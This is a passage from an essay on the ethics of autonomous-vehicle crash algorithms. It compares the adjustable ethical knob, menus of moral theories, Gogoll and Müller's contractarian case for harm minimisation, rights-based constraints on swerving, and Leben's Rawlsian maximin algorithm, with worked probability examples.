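With the dial at 0.95, the car will stay on course and kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk from swerving, because the weighted harm to the passenger is greater (0.095 against 0.05). At 0.99, it will do the same to avoid a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would tolerate such settings and want regulators or courts to decide how selfish a setting may be. They agree with the philosopher Patrick Lin that a manufacturer could be liable for offering an illegal setting. The dial is also easy to misread. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the passenger's relative weight by half, but moving it the same distance from 0.85 to 0.95 more than triples it.

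For larger groups, the car multiplies each score by the number of people at risk. If the first example, with x at 0.6, had four passengers in the car and two people in the road, swerving would score 4 × 0.30 = 1.20 and holding course would score 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. The car would therefore hold course, whereas it swerved with one passenger.

One person's setting also governs the other three passengers, and an altruistic owner may put them in more danger than an impartial rule would. If she sets x to 0.4, swerving scores 4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 and holding course scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the car swerves. Swerving leads to 2.0 expected deaths, compared with 1.8 for holding course. Her friends bear most of the added risk to the passengers, though they may never have seen the setting.

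### A menu of moral theories

In the Sheffield system, the driver picks a moral theory on the car's screen. Each theory ranks the same eight concerns in a different order. These concerns cover harm to people inside and outside the car, to other occupied vehicles, and to animals and objects. In most crashes, the four that matter most are the number of people harmed, how badly the car harms any one of them, the safety of its passengers, and the safety of people outside.

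| Theory | First concern | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarianism** | Number harmed | Severity | Passengers and people outside, equally | |
| **Distributive justice** | Severity | Number harmed | Passengers and people outside, equally | |
| **Deontological** | People outside, and children or incapacitated people in the car, equally | Number harmed | Severity | Other passengers |
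| **Kantian** | People outside | Number harmed | Passengers | Severity |
| **Altruism** | People outside | Passengers | Number harmed | Severity |
| **Ethical egoism** | Passengers | People outside | Number harmed | Severity |

Under the distributive justice setting, the car would injure two people lightly rather than kill one, following the philosopher John Rawls's concern for whoever ends up worst off. Only the deontological setting gives special protection to children and incapacitated passengers. Millan Blanquel and colleagues explain that healthy adults know and accept the risk of riding in the car, whereas a child does not.

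The engineers also limit what a driver may choose. Egoism applies only when there are as many people outside the car as in it, because the engineers hold that one life cannot count for more than two. A driver alone in her car who picks egoism therefore gets no priority over two pedestrians. In effect, the egoistic car minimises the number of people harmed and puts its passengers first only when the numbers are equal.

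A driver may learn less than she expects from the names of the theories. For example, Kant's ban on treating people merely as means does not obviously put pedestrians first. A car that hits someone who happens to be in its way does that person terrible harm, but it does not use them to save the passenger, who would have been just as safe on an empty road. Another philosopher could draw up a different Kantian order, so a driver needs to see the order itself to understand what she is choosing.

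For her doctoral thesis, *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, Millan Blanquel (2021) built and simulated five of the settings, leaving out the separate deontological one. The choice of theory changed who got hurt in some crashes but not in others. In the first crash, all five cars turned left because that was the least severe option. In the second, the utilitarian car kept straight on and hit one person, while the Kantian and altruistic cars turned left to spare the pedestrians, which put their own passengers in greater danger. In one version of the third, the utilitarian car kept straight on into the pedestrians and the distributive justice car turned right.

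Software may not be able to follow every ethical theory equally well. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) used human feedback to train a decision component for self-driving cars, once to minimise casualties and once to follow Kant's ban. The component did not learn the two theories equally well, even though the conditions were identical. If a manufacturer trained the options on its menu this way, the car could follow one theory closely and another only roughly.

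### Comparing priorities in pairs

People who cannot name their moral theory may still know which of two considerations matters more to them. Culaste and Calorio (2024), in *An AHP-Based Decision Support System for the Safety Prioritization Problem*, build the owner's setting from such comparisons. They use the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a standard method for decisions with several criteria. Before travelling, the owner compares criteria such as legal consequences, public acceptance, costs after the collision and her own conscience, two at a time. The software turns her answers into weights and uses them to work out whose safety comes first.

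Suppose an owner compares only three criteria. She rates conscience three times as important as legal consequences, and legal consequences twice as important as cost. If she is consistent, she rates conscience six times as important as cost, and the weights are about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If she rates conscience only twice as important as cost, her answers conflict, and the method gives compromise weights of about 0.55, 0.26 and 0.19. The car can then use these weights in a weighted sum to compare its options.

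Culaste and Calorio demonstrate the method on one hypothetical collision. The method lets the owner express her preferences in more ways than a single dial would, but some of the criteria concern what the crash will cost her. An owner who gave cost a high weight could have a car that steers towards whoever is cheapest to compensate, and a serious defence of moral autonomy doesn't require giving her that option.

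Culaste and Calorio cite as a precedent a study that used the same method to rank patients waiting for organ transplants. That study proposed a unified framework for all the patients, but in the car, one of the people at risk sets the weights for everyone.

### Letting the car set the dial

Later work on the knob moves away from direct choice. In *A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) simulate cars that learn from collisions how to set their own dials, to balance the passengers' moral preferences against social values. Each car has a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. A genetic algorithm tunes these numbers over many generations by keeping the networks that perform best, then combining and altering them.

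According to student lecture notes on the method, cartabinaria's *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, the dial now records the car's own assessment of how much the lives inside and outside should count, rather than the passenger's attitude. The attitude the passenger selected is only one input to that assessment, along with who is present and how badly each might be hurt. A simulated car earns a reward if it turns when the average car would have gone straight, and a penalty if it goes straight when the average car would have turned. By Millar's standard, this looks like paternalism again, because the people who design the rewards have taken back much of the authority that the original knob gave the passenger.

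Contissa and colleagues have also simulated people adjusting their own dials when selfish settings carry a penalty, such as a higher insurance premium, a fine or a bad conscience. They ran 1,000 simulated agents through 1,000 rounds of crashes, each between one passenger and one pedestrian. In their preliminary results, the population quickly became egoistic when the penalty was small, and became altruistic when it was large. Real drivers may respond less neatly, but if they behave at all like this, whoever sets the premium or the fine strongly influences how the cars behave, even though every driver remains free to choose.

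### Crashes in which the passenger is safe

The knob has no effect when only people outside the car are at risk, as in Foot's tram case. A driver who agrees with Thomson's later view of the bystander therefore cannot set her car to follow it.

The death-minimising rule that Contissa and colleagues add for these crashes is open to dispute. In one of their examples, holding course gives a single pedestrian a 0.9 risk of death, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 0.6 risk. The car should hold course if the aim is to minimise expected deaths (0.9 rather than 1.8), but swerve if the aim is to protect whoever is worst off, since the highest risk anyone faces is then 0.6 rather than 0.9. Contissa and colleagues reject the second aim, arguing that someone who did not know which of the four people she would be should prefer an average risk of 0.225 to one of 0.45. Their argument is respectable,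 but philosophers disagree about it, and the designers have settled the question for everyone by choosing the rule.

Whether this is a flaw depends on why drivers should choose at all. Millar's reason is that the passenger's own life is at stake. On that view, she has no special claim when she is safe, and her dial should have no effect. But if drivers should choose because contested moral questions belong to individuals, they should be able to choose in this crash as in any other. The Sheffield menu goes further towards allowing this, because its utilitarian and distributive justice settings can also give different results for third parties. A passenger in no danger would then be choosing the theory that determines which strangers die, and it is hard to see what entitles her to do so.

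### The person who did not consent

A patient who refuses chemotherapy bears the consequences herself, but a passenger who sets his car to protect him has decided that the child on the mountain road will die, without her consent or her parents'. One reader of Crisp's post compared the choice instead to doctors letting one of two patients decide who gets the only available organ. Most people would keep it for themselves, and no hospital would think that letting them do so respected autonomy. The reader concluded that the decision has to be collective, which in practice means regulation.

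Millar's best answer is that somebody has to choose in advance, and that the passenger's life is at risk while the manufacturer's is not. That is a good reason to prefer the passenger to the engineer, but not to the child, whose life is equally at risk and who cannot reach the controls. A defender could add that a common rule would also kill people who never agreed to it, so lack of consent is an objection to every answer. But people on foot can vote on a common rule or campaign against it, while they have no say in how a stranger sets his dial.

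The medical analogy holds for part of the dial. A passenger travelling alone who turns it towards altruism gives up some of his own safety to protect others, much as the patient gives up something of his own, but turning it towards egoism makes other people less safe. A dial that ran only from 0 to 0.5 would allow altruism but not egoism, in line with Nyholm's idea of common limits. Friends and children in the car would still need protection from the owner's altruism, perhaps through a rule that she may lower the weight on her own life but not on theirs.

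Other limits are possible. *Customizable Ethics Settings* would let regulators forbid settings that discriminate by race or gender, and *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* argues for mandatory defaults that users can change only within limits. But limits that protect pedestrians also make wider acceptance less likely. Buyers deterred by a compulsory impartial rule presumably want more protection for themselves, and a dial that stops at 0.5 doesn't offer it. If regulators let the dial go further to attract these buyers, it would put people outside the car, who had no part in the sale, at greater risk.

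## The case for one harm-minimising rule for every car

Gogoll and Müller argue that selfish settings, if everybody chooses them, put drivers at greater risk as well as pedestrians. Their argument is contractarian, meaning that it defends a rule by showing that self-interested people have reason to agree to it. Nobody has to believe beforehand that saving more lives is morally better. It runs as follows:

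1. If people choose their own settings, each person is safer with a selfish setting, whatever the others choose.
2. People who would prefer a moral setting give it up once they see others taking advantage of it.
3. When every car is selfish, everyone is at greater risk than if every car minimised harm.
4. Nobody knows what position she will be in when a crash happens, so the common rule that is best for her is the one that minimises harm overall.
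5. No driver can bring this about alone, so the state should require it.

Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, reconstruct Gogoll and Müller's reasoning in detail but reject the conclusion because it gives bystanders no special protection. Gogoll and Müller allow only two settings, one that puts the car's occupants above everyone else and one that minimises harm to all. They imagine selfish people, who choose the first setting from the start, and moral people, who would die to save a larger number. The moral people don't want to be exploited by those who would never do the same, so they gradually switch to the first setting too.

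Gogoll and Müller give the example of Johanna, a driver who in effect plays against everyone else in traffic. According to Pan's (2022) summary in *Autonomous cars*, she has a strong reason to put her own life first even if she believes that every other car minimises harm. As with the fishing crews, trust in others is not enough. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the government to write the rule into an industry standard that binds manufacturers directly. They doubt that manufacturers would agree on such a standard themselves, because the companies are spread around the world and their customers would prefer something else.

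### Three people in two cars

Gogoll and Müller illustrate the shared loss with two cars, one carrying two people and the other carrying one. Each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats. Everyone in one of the cars will die, and the software in one car chooses which car that is. Each car is equally likely to be the one that chooses.

If both cars are selfish, one person dies when the fuller car chooses and two die when the other car chooses, so the expected number of deaths is 1.5. If both minimise harm, the person travelling alone always dies, so the expected number is 1. Dividing by the three people involved gives each person's risk, which is 1/2 with selfish cars and 1/3 with harm-minimising ones.

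These two figures show that universal selfishness is worse for everyone, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires that each person gain by being selfish. The figures needed to test this are not in Gogoll and Müller's example, but they follow from the same assumptions. If a woman chooses the selfish setting while the other two people minimise harm, she is safe in the fuller car, because whichever car chooses will save the pair. She is alone one time in three, and then dies only if the other car chooses, so her risk of death is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

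Now suppose she minimises harm and the other two are selfish. When she is alone, she dies whichever car chooses, which adds 1/3 to her risk of death. When she is in the fuller car, she dies if the other car chooses, which adds 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Her total risk is 2/3.

| Her risk of death | The other two minimise harm | The other two are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **She minimises harm** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
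| **She is selfish** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Being selfish lowers her risk by 1/6 in both columns, so it is her dominant strategy. The others are in the same position, so all three end up with a risk of 1/2 when they could have had 1/3. This ordering of risks (1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3) makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

The example also shows how moral settings could disappear one at a time. Each person who switches to a selfish setting lowers her own risk by 1/6 and raises the risk to each of the other two by 1/6. After the first person switches, her risk is 1/6 and the others each face 1/2. A second person then switches and lowers her risk to 1/3, which is what it would have been if nobody had switched. The last person's risk is now 2/3, so she switches too, and everyone's risk becomes 1/2.

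The drivers would have done no better if every car always sacrificed its own occupants. Two people would die when the fuller car chose and one when the other did, which again averages 1.5. The harm-minimising rule leads to fewer deaths than either the selfish or the selfless rule because it takes account of how many people are in each car.

### How selfish people have to be

The table counts only a person's own risk. Her setting makes a difference only when she is alone and her car chooses, and a selfish setting then saves her but kills two others. If she values a stranger's life at more than half her own, she has no reason to turn selfish, even when everybody else has. Selfishness is therefore dominant only for people who value strangers' lives less than that. Gogoll and Müller's crowding-out premise is meant to cover some of the others, but it assumes that decent people stop making sacrifices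 when they feel exploited, which only experiments can test.

The dilemma doesn't by itself justify a single setting either, because a large enough premium or fine can also restrain people, as it did in Contissa and colleagues' simulations. A defender of personal settings could therefore accept everything in the table and propose a tax on selfish settings instead. In the three-person example, the tax would work if drivers disliked paying it more than they disliked the extra 1/6 risk of death in such a crash. It might not need to be large, since these crashes are very rare.

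Gogoll and Müller could answer that a tax lets rich drivers buy protection by putting other people at greater risk, and that a standard built into the car is easier to enforce. These are sensible points, but they concern fairness and administration and do not follow from the game itself.

### From an unknown seat to the lowest total

To show that the common rule should minimise harm, Gogoll and Müller set game theory aside and ask which rule one person should want for everybody. She doesn't know which position she will be in when a crash happens, so they think she should treat every position as equally likely. If a rule leads to D expected deaths among N people, her risk of dying is then D ÷ N. With N fixed, the rule with the fewest expected deaths gives her the best chance of surviving.

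This works whatever her attitude to risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that in expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a person facing only two possible outcomes prefers whichever option makes the better outcome more likely. If the outcomes are living and dying, everyone who would rather live makes the same choice.

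Hübner and White compare this step to an argument by the economist John Harsanyi about how a society should distribute resources. Harsanyi asked what a rational person would choose if she had the same probability, 1/N, of ending up in each of N positions. Her expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for her, is

(1/N × U₁) + (1/N × U₂) + … + (1/N × U_N)

This equals the group's average utility, so self-interest leads her to pick the distribution with the highest average. Mongin (2001) traces the idea in welfare economics to William Vickrey and, above all, to Harsanyi.

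In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present, the chooser is an observer who could take anyone's place, with that person's tastes and other traits. One option is morally better than another if the observer would prefer it. Rawls later used a similar observer but forbade probabilities and required maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. The case for minimising total harm therefore depends on the observer having an equal chance of being anyone, as well as not knowing who they will be.

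According to Hübner and White, Harsanyi imposes equal chances of being in any position as a moral constraint, to make the choice impartial, while Gogoll and Müller take them as a fact about road users, who can't foresee their place in a crash. Gogoll and Müller's argument therefore depends on what real people can predict about themselves, while Harsanyi's is unaffected by real people knowing who they are.

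Whether a harm-minimising rule serves people's self-interest also depends on what they want. Bracanović points out that people may care less about a statistical advantage than about putting their families first or making their own decisions when lives are at stake. He allows that this may be irrational, but someone arguing from self-interest can't simply replace people's interests with better ones. For example, a father who would rather die than lose his daughter does not want the rule that gives him the best chance of survival.

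### One life on each side

In some crashes, the number of deaths is the same whether or not anyone is ready to make a sacrifice, although Gogoll and Müller write, in a passage that Bracanović quotes, that it is "necessarily higher" when nobody is. If two cars carry one person each and one of the two people must die, there is one death under any setting. If each car's setting is equally likely to decide who dies, each person's risk is 1/2, whether both cars are set to protect their own occupant or to pick at random with equal odds.

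A driver still benefits from being selfish. If the other driver's car tosses a coin, the selfish driver's risk is 1/4 and the other driver's is 3/4. But she only shifts the danger to the other driver, and when both are selfish, neither is worse off than if both had been fair. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because there is no shared loss for a common rule to prevent.

Many cars carry only a driver, which reduces the benefit of a universal rule. If nine in ten of these dilemmas were one against one and the tenth were the three-person crash, the rule would lower each person's risk from 0.50 to about 0.48. A single driver who tampered with her software would lower hers to about 0.24, so regulators would have to police a strong incentive to tamper in order to secure a small reduction in everyone's risk.

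The best reply is that real crashes seldom offer equal odds. In Contissa and colleagues' example, the risk was 0.5 for the passenger if the car swerved and 0.9 for somebody outside if it did not. Suppose the person outside is in another car, and each of the two was equally likely to be in either position. If both choose selfish settings, each faces a risk of 0.45. If both minimise harm, each faces 0.25. If only one is selfish, that driver faces no risk and the other faces 0.70. The two drivers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma again, even with only one life on each side.

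If swerving were instead more dangerous than holding course, selfish and harm-minimising cars would both hold course, and the settings would make no difference. The benefit of a common rule therefore depends on how often a car can spare other people a large risk by exposing its passenger to a smaller one. Gogoll and Müller's example shows that such a rule can benefit everyone, but it can't establish how large the benefit would be.

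### People who know where they will be

Nobody can foresee a particular crash, but most people know a good deal about how they travel. In the three-person example, someone who always drives alone has a 1/2 risk of dying if every car is selfish, and is certain to die if every car minimises deaths. For someone who always travels in a pair, the risk falls from 1/2 to zero under the minimising rule. A person gains from the rule only if she is alone in fewer than half of such crashes.

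Gogoll and Müller come close to admitting this when they ask whether their rule would encourage people to share cars to be targeted less often. They even consider whether people might pay others to ride with them, though they think this highly unlikely. But a driver who can lower her risk by filling empty seats isn't ignorant of her position.

Pedestrians raise the same difficulty. In another invented example, half the dilemmas set one passenger against two pedestrians, and the other half two passengers against one pedestrian. The table compares three rules that a state could impose on every car.

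| Rule in every car | Risk to a passenger | Risk to a pedestrian | Expected deaths per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passengers first** | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Minimise deaths** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Pedestrians first** | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

Someone who is equally likely to be a passenger or a pedestrian faces a risk of 1/3 if cars minimise deaths and 1/2 under either priority rule, so she should want cars to minimise deaths, as Gogoll and Müller recommend. Of the three rules, this one is safest for anyone whose chance of being the passenger is between 1/3 and 2/3. Self-interest favours putting pedestrians first for people below that range, such as someone who only walks, and passengers first for people above it, such as someone who only rides.

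Mihály Héder, who also wants road users to settle the question by compromise, replies that the same person may walk in the morning, cycle during the day and take a self-driving cab in the evening. He thinks this makes cars easier to agree on than other social questions, where people's identities are more fixed. His argument holds for many city dwellers but is less convincing for a person who can't afford to ride, or a commuter who walks only from her garage to her desk. People also don't seem to take an impartial view unprompted. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* found that people's preferences depended strongly on whether they were considering the crash as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer.

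Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) offer a test for cases like this in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that whether a measure is in someone's interest depends on her risks when the decision is made, not on what happens to her later. This is their reply to the worry that self-driving cars, even if they saved many lives, would kill some people who would otherwise have lived. A glued-in windscreen may delay rescuers long enough that a trapped driver dies, but it was still in her interest because it made her safer overall. They add that the reply fails if the measure raises the risk to an identifiable group.

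The harm-minimising rule passes this test if everyone has equal chances, because even the person who dies alone in her car had a lower risk under the rule than she would have had among selfish cars. If chances are unequal, however, habitual solo drivers and people who never walk are identifiable groups whose risk goes up. Comparing the rule with human driving instead would give Gogoll and Müller no reason to prefer one setting to the other. Self-driving cars might prevent so many ordinary crashes that everybody would be safer than today, but this would probably be true of selfish self-driving cars as well.

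### What "minimise harm" leaves open

Gogoll and Müller sum up their rule as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They concede in a footnote that the rule leaves important questions open, including whether people of all ages count equally and whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians or only people in motor vehicles.

Their own reasoning favours including pedestrians. Hübner and White observe that a person who doesn't know her position might be a bystander, so she has no reason to leave bystanders out. Age is harder to settle this way. Suppose that a car must hit either a child with seventy years left to live or a man of eighty with eight. Counting lives gives a tie. A self-interested person choosing a rule for her whole life would probably count years and spare the child, because she would rather be protected while she has seventy years to lose. But the man of eighty has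 no selfish reason to agree, because he knows that he may still be a pedestrian or a passenger but won't be a child again.

Injuries raise a similar problem. People who don't know their positions can all agree to minimise deaths, but they may disagree about how many broken legs are as bad as one death, since a dancer loses different things from a broken leg than a typist does. Harsanyi's observer has to take on each person's tastes in turn and put the results on one scale. A regulator would have to do something similar, and also choose the weights and tolerances that decide close cases.

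The maxim is also unclear about whether cars should minimise harm in each crash or across all crashes. Héder starts from the same contractarian idea but concludes, for practical reasons, that the car should brake hard and never swerve. The car can't be certain what it has detected. A pedestrian may jump the same way the car swerves. And if people know that cars swerve to save the larger number, somebody could step into the road to make a car kill its passenger. A simple rule lets everyone predict what the car will do and adjust to it, much as traffic lights do.

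Héder accepts that his rule would cause some tragic deaths that a human driver might have prevented. But if it led to fewer deaths in the long run, a person who didn't know her position should prefer it to a rule that minimised harm in each crash. Gogoll and Müller could then adopt Héder's rule and keep their principle, but they would have to drop the idea that a car should count the people at risk before each collision. Whether they should do so depends on facts about sensors and human behaviour that their thought experiment can't provide.

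### If the chances are not equal

The conclusion can be saved by following Harsanyi and treating equal chances as a requirement of fairness. A solo driver should then set aside what she knows about her habits when she judges the rule, because those habits don't make her life more important than anyone else's. This moral argument is serious and doesn't depend on how often anybody walks. But a driver who rejects impartiality can reject it, so it loses the main attraction of Gogoll and Müller's approach, which was to reach a common rule without asking people to share a moral theory.

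Nyholm would not regard that as much of a loss. He objects to setting moral values aside and asking only what self-interested people would choose. After a crash, he says, people will want to know whether a moral value or principle directly justified the way it happened. This matters most when the victim's chances were never equal. The rule does not give a woman who always drives alone her best chance of surviving, so that can't be the justification offered to her family if she is killed. They could still be told that her life counted the same as each of the two lives the car saved, which is at least a reason they can examine.

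Anyone who wants to keep the appeal to self-interest has to offer something to the people who lose under the harm-minimising rule. Minimising harm prevents deaths overall, so those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose, for example through lower insurance premiums for solo drivers. Another possibility is to change the rule so that machines choose at random. Bodenschatz (2025) considers this in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, because many people approve of minimising harm but don't want to buy a machine that is certain to sacrifice them in some situations. In the three-person crash, a coin toss would result in 1.5 expected deaths, no fewer than selfish settings. A lottery that saved the pair two times in three would reduce that to about 1.33. The habitual solo driver's risk of death would then be 2/3, compared with certain death under strict minimising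 and 1/2 among selfish cars.

Without equal chances, the argument doesn't show that each person has a selfish reason to want harm minimised. It still works for people who are sometimes alone and sometimes in company, sometimes riding and sometimes on foot, provided they aren't mostly in one position. Such people may be a majority in some cities, which would be enough to pass a law but not to show that everyone had reason to accept it. The argument also still counts against unrestricted driver choice. In the original example, each selfish setting adds an expected 1/6 of a death, so a driver can't defend hers by saying that everyone else is free to do the same. If all three drivers choose selfish settings, her risk is 1/2, compared with 1/3 if none of them does.

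## Objections from rights and fairness to minimising total harm

In 1975 the philosopher John Harris described a scheme that would lower people's risk of an early death. Everyone gets a lottery number. Whenever two or more patients need different organs to survive and none are available, a computer draws a number at random, and doctors kill the healthy person who holds it and transplant the organs. One person dies instead of at least two. Someone who is equally likely to be the donor or any one of the patients should therefore welcome the scheme, yet most people find it appalling.

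Hübner and White argue that Gogoll and Müller's case for minimising harm relies on the same reasoning as this survival lottery. Suppose a car swerves onto the pavement and kills one man to spare two people in the road. Like the healthy donor, he was in no danger until somebody included him in the calculation. Most crashes may involve only people who are already at risk, but anyone who defends the argument on that ground concedes that people who are not at risk deserve different treatment. An argument from equal chances gives no reason to treat them differently.

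### People who were in no danger

Hübner and White would let a car minimise harm among the people already involved in a crash. They would not let it harm uninvolved people to save those involved, regardless of how many people are in each group. They offer two ways to distinguish involved from uninvolved people.

The rights version uses Foot's distinction between duties not to injure people and duties to help them. In another of her cases, a doctor can give a scarce drug either to one patient who needs a huge dose or to five who need less. He may save the five, because all six have only a right to his help. He may not kill someone to save five patients with that person's organs, because the right not to be injured outranks the five patients' right to help. With self-driving cars, an uninvolved person is someone who would not be harmed if the car took no action.

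Hübner and White admit that Foot might object, because her tram driver injures people whichever track he takes. They reply that whoever designs a car's software is more like Thomson's bystander than the driver. The comparison is doubtful, because the bystander had nothing to do with the runaway trolley, whereas the designer helped put the car on the road. If hitting the people ahead counts as killing them rather than just failing to help them, the rights version no longer gives the man on the pavement any priority.

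The claims version comes from a 1976 paper in which Thomson imagined five railway workers on the main track and a picnicker on the side track. The workers know about the danger and earn higher wages because of it. The mayor invited the picnicker and guaranteed the spot was safe. If the mayor is at the switch, Thomson argued, he should let the trolley hit the five, because the picnicker has a stronger claim against him. Similarly, a woman in a roadside café can reasonably expect to be safe there. She has not chosen to take part in traffic, and she may not benefit from self-driving cars.

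The two versions give different answers for many of the people a car might hit.

| Person at risk | Rights version | Claims version |
|---|---|---|
| **Man on the pavement, hit only if the car swerves** | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |
| **Driver in the next lane, hit only if the car swerves** | Uninvolved | Involved |
| **Woman in a café, hit only if the car does not swerve** | Involved | Uninvolved |
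| **Adult crossing the road, hit only if the car does not swerve** | Involved | Involved |
| **Passenger, killed only if the car swerves** | Uninvolved | Involved |

The last row matters for who should control the car. In Millar's mountain-road case, the passenger is safe if the car carries on, so on the rights version it may not kill him to save the child, or even ten children. In such cases the rights version protects a passenger as firmly as an egoistic setting does. Hübner and White's suggested rule forbids swerving into occupied areas such as neighbouring lanes, pavements and buildings. That doesn't rule out swerving into a bare wall, but the passenger still fits their definition of an uninvolved person. On the claims version, the car may sacrifice him because he chose to ride and enjoys the benefits.

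Both versions give the same result for a swerve into a bystander. Suppose a car cannot stop before it reaches five people crossing the road, and can avoid them only by killing one man on the pavement. A harm-minimising car swerves. Under Hübner and White's constraint, it stays on course and kills the five, and it would do the same if there were fifty. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people in the original case would have a 5/6 risk of death under the constraint and a 1/6 risk without it, so that person's chances of survival can't justify the constraint. It instead offers people a place where no car will be deliberately aimed at them. Hübner and White think this would make self-driving cars more acceptable to the public, which is plausible, though they offer no direct evidence for it.

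The constraint is harder to defend when the danger to the bystander is small. If a car may never endanger him, it may not take a 1% risk of hitting him even to save five people from near-certain death. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, accepts something close to this. He argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others, even if one should divert the trolley in the standard case. Almost any swerve in traffic imposes some risk on somebody, so a regulator would have to decide how small a risk the software may ignore. That decision would raise the same problem as choosing the width of a tolerance band.

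### How a car would tell who is involved

Hübner and White do not choose between the two versions or turn them into detailed rules for software. To implement the rights version, an engineer would first have to define what it means for the car to take no action. The answer is obvious for a trolley, but a car that kept its wheels straight on a bend would leave the road. The engineer could define inaction as braking hard in the lane, simulate that path, and mark everyone the car would hit as involved.

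The simulation gives probabilities, so the engineer would also need a threshold for counting someone as involved. A cyclist with a 2% risk if the car brakes and a 50% risk if it swerves is not clearly in either category. A planner that starts afresh every tenth of a second might also begin to swerve, recalculate who is in its path, and count the man on the pavement as involved. The constraint would then no longer protect him. To prevent this, the software would have to fix its list of involved people at the start of the emergency, and somebody would have to define when an emergency starts.

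The claims version looks easier, because a map can mark pavements, parks and café terraces as places the car must not enter, and other drivers could predict what such a car would do. But location is a crude substitute for the things that mattered in Thomson's case, such as warnings, promises and consent. A child who chases a ball into the road has hardly accepted its dangers. The case for consent is weak even for adults, since many have to cross a road to get to work.

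Kauppinen argues that when designers decide how a car should respond to an inevitable accident, they must consider people's moral responsibility as well as the size and probability of the harm. On this kind of view, a driver who ran a red light might have to bear a risk that a pedestrian with the right of way would not. The car's camera can detect the red light but not whether the driver was drunk or rushing a sick child to hospital. To reflect people's moral claims more closely, the software would need more information about them, which it would have at most a few seconds to gather.

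### Protecting whoever faces the greatest risk

Derek Leben, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, gives priority to the person in the greatest danger, wherever that person is. In his proposal, *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then takes the action that a self-interested person would accept from a fair bargaining position. Leben follows Rawls in assuming that such a person would use maximin, which here means making the lowest probability of survival as high as possible.

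*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians.

| | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brake and hold course** | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Swerve into the wall** | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The lowest chance of survival is higher if the car brakes, so it brakes and hits the pedestrians, with 3.81 expected deaths compared with 1.03 for swerving. If the pedestrians' chance of surviving a collision were 0.01 and the passenger's were 0.05, the car would swerve. Maximin strictly puts the worst-off person first, so, as with other strict rankings, a difference smaller than the error in the estimates can decide whether one person or four will probably die.

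If two actions have the same lowest chance of survival, the software sets it aside and compares the next lowest. How it does this can change the car's choice. Suppose one action is certain to kill one person, the other is certain to kill four, and everyone else is certain to live. If the software sets aside one person at a time, the second-lowest chance is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so the car saves the four. If it sets aside every zero at once, only chances of 1 remain for both actions, so it chooses at random.

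Leben considers the objection that his algorithm rewards fragility. In the example, the car spares the passenger because hitting the wall would be so dangerous to him, so a less protective car would give him a stronger claim to be spared. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben replies that these crashes are rare and that safety precautions help people in all the others. This seems right about how people would behave, but it doesn't answer the complaint of four pedestrians who would probably have lived if the passenger had bought a sturdier car.

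Leben also has to explain why a person who didn't know her position would care only about the worst one. Geoff Keeling rejects the proposal in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). He appeals to a principle of expected utility theory about three prospects, one bad, one slightly better and one much better. If the chance of the bad prospect is small enough, a rational person will prefer a gamble between the bad one and the much better one to the certainty of the middle one. Maximin violates this principle because it favours the certain middle prospect, however unlikely a person is to end up in the worst position.

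Suppose a runaway lorry is heading towards a crowd of 100. If it holds course, one person has a 0.01 chance of survival and the other 99 have a 0.99 chance. If it swerves, all 100 have a 0.02 chance. Maximin favours swerving, which leads to 98 expected deaths, compared with about two for holding course. Someone equally likely to be any member of the crowd would have a 98% chance of survival if the lorry held course and a 2% chance if it swerved. It is hard to believe that she would choose swerving to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of being slightly worse off.

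Keeling also notes that Rawls meant maximin for distributing primary goods, the things people need whatever else they want. Survival is a primary good, but a probability of survival may not be.

Contissa and colleagues use a closer case, in which one pedestrian faces a 0.9 risk if the car holds course and three passers-by each face a 0.6 risk if it swerves. Holding course minimises the total, but maximin requires swerving. Contissa and colleagues prefer to minimise the total, because holding course halves the average risk for someone behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, who doesn't know which of the four people she will be. (Their paper misprints the average for swerving as 0.5 instead of 0.45.) They add that whether the risk beforehand was 0.9 or 0.6 makes little difference to someone who dies.

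This second argument concerns results rather than risks. If the three passers-by's risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them dies is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. Swerving is then more likely than holding course to kill somebody, so even a car designed to protect only whoever ends up worst off should hold course. If the three would all live or all die together, the chance of any death from swerving is only 0.6, and such a car should swerve. Leben's algorithm does not account for whether the risks are linked, because it uses only each person's separate probability.

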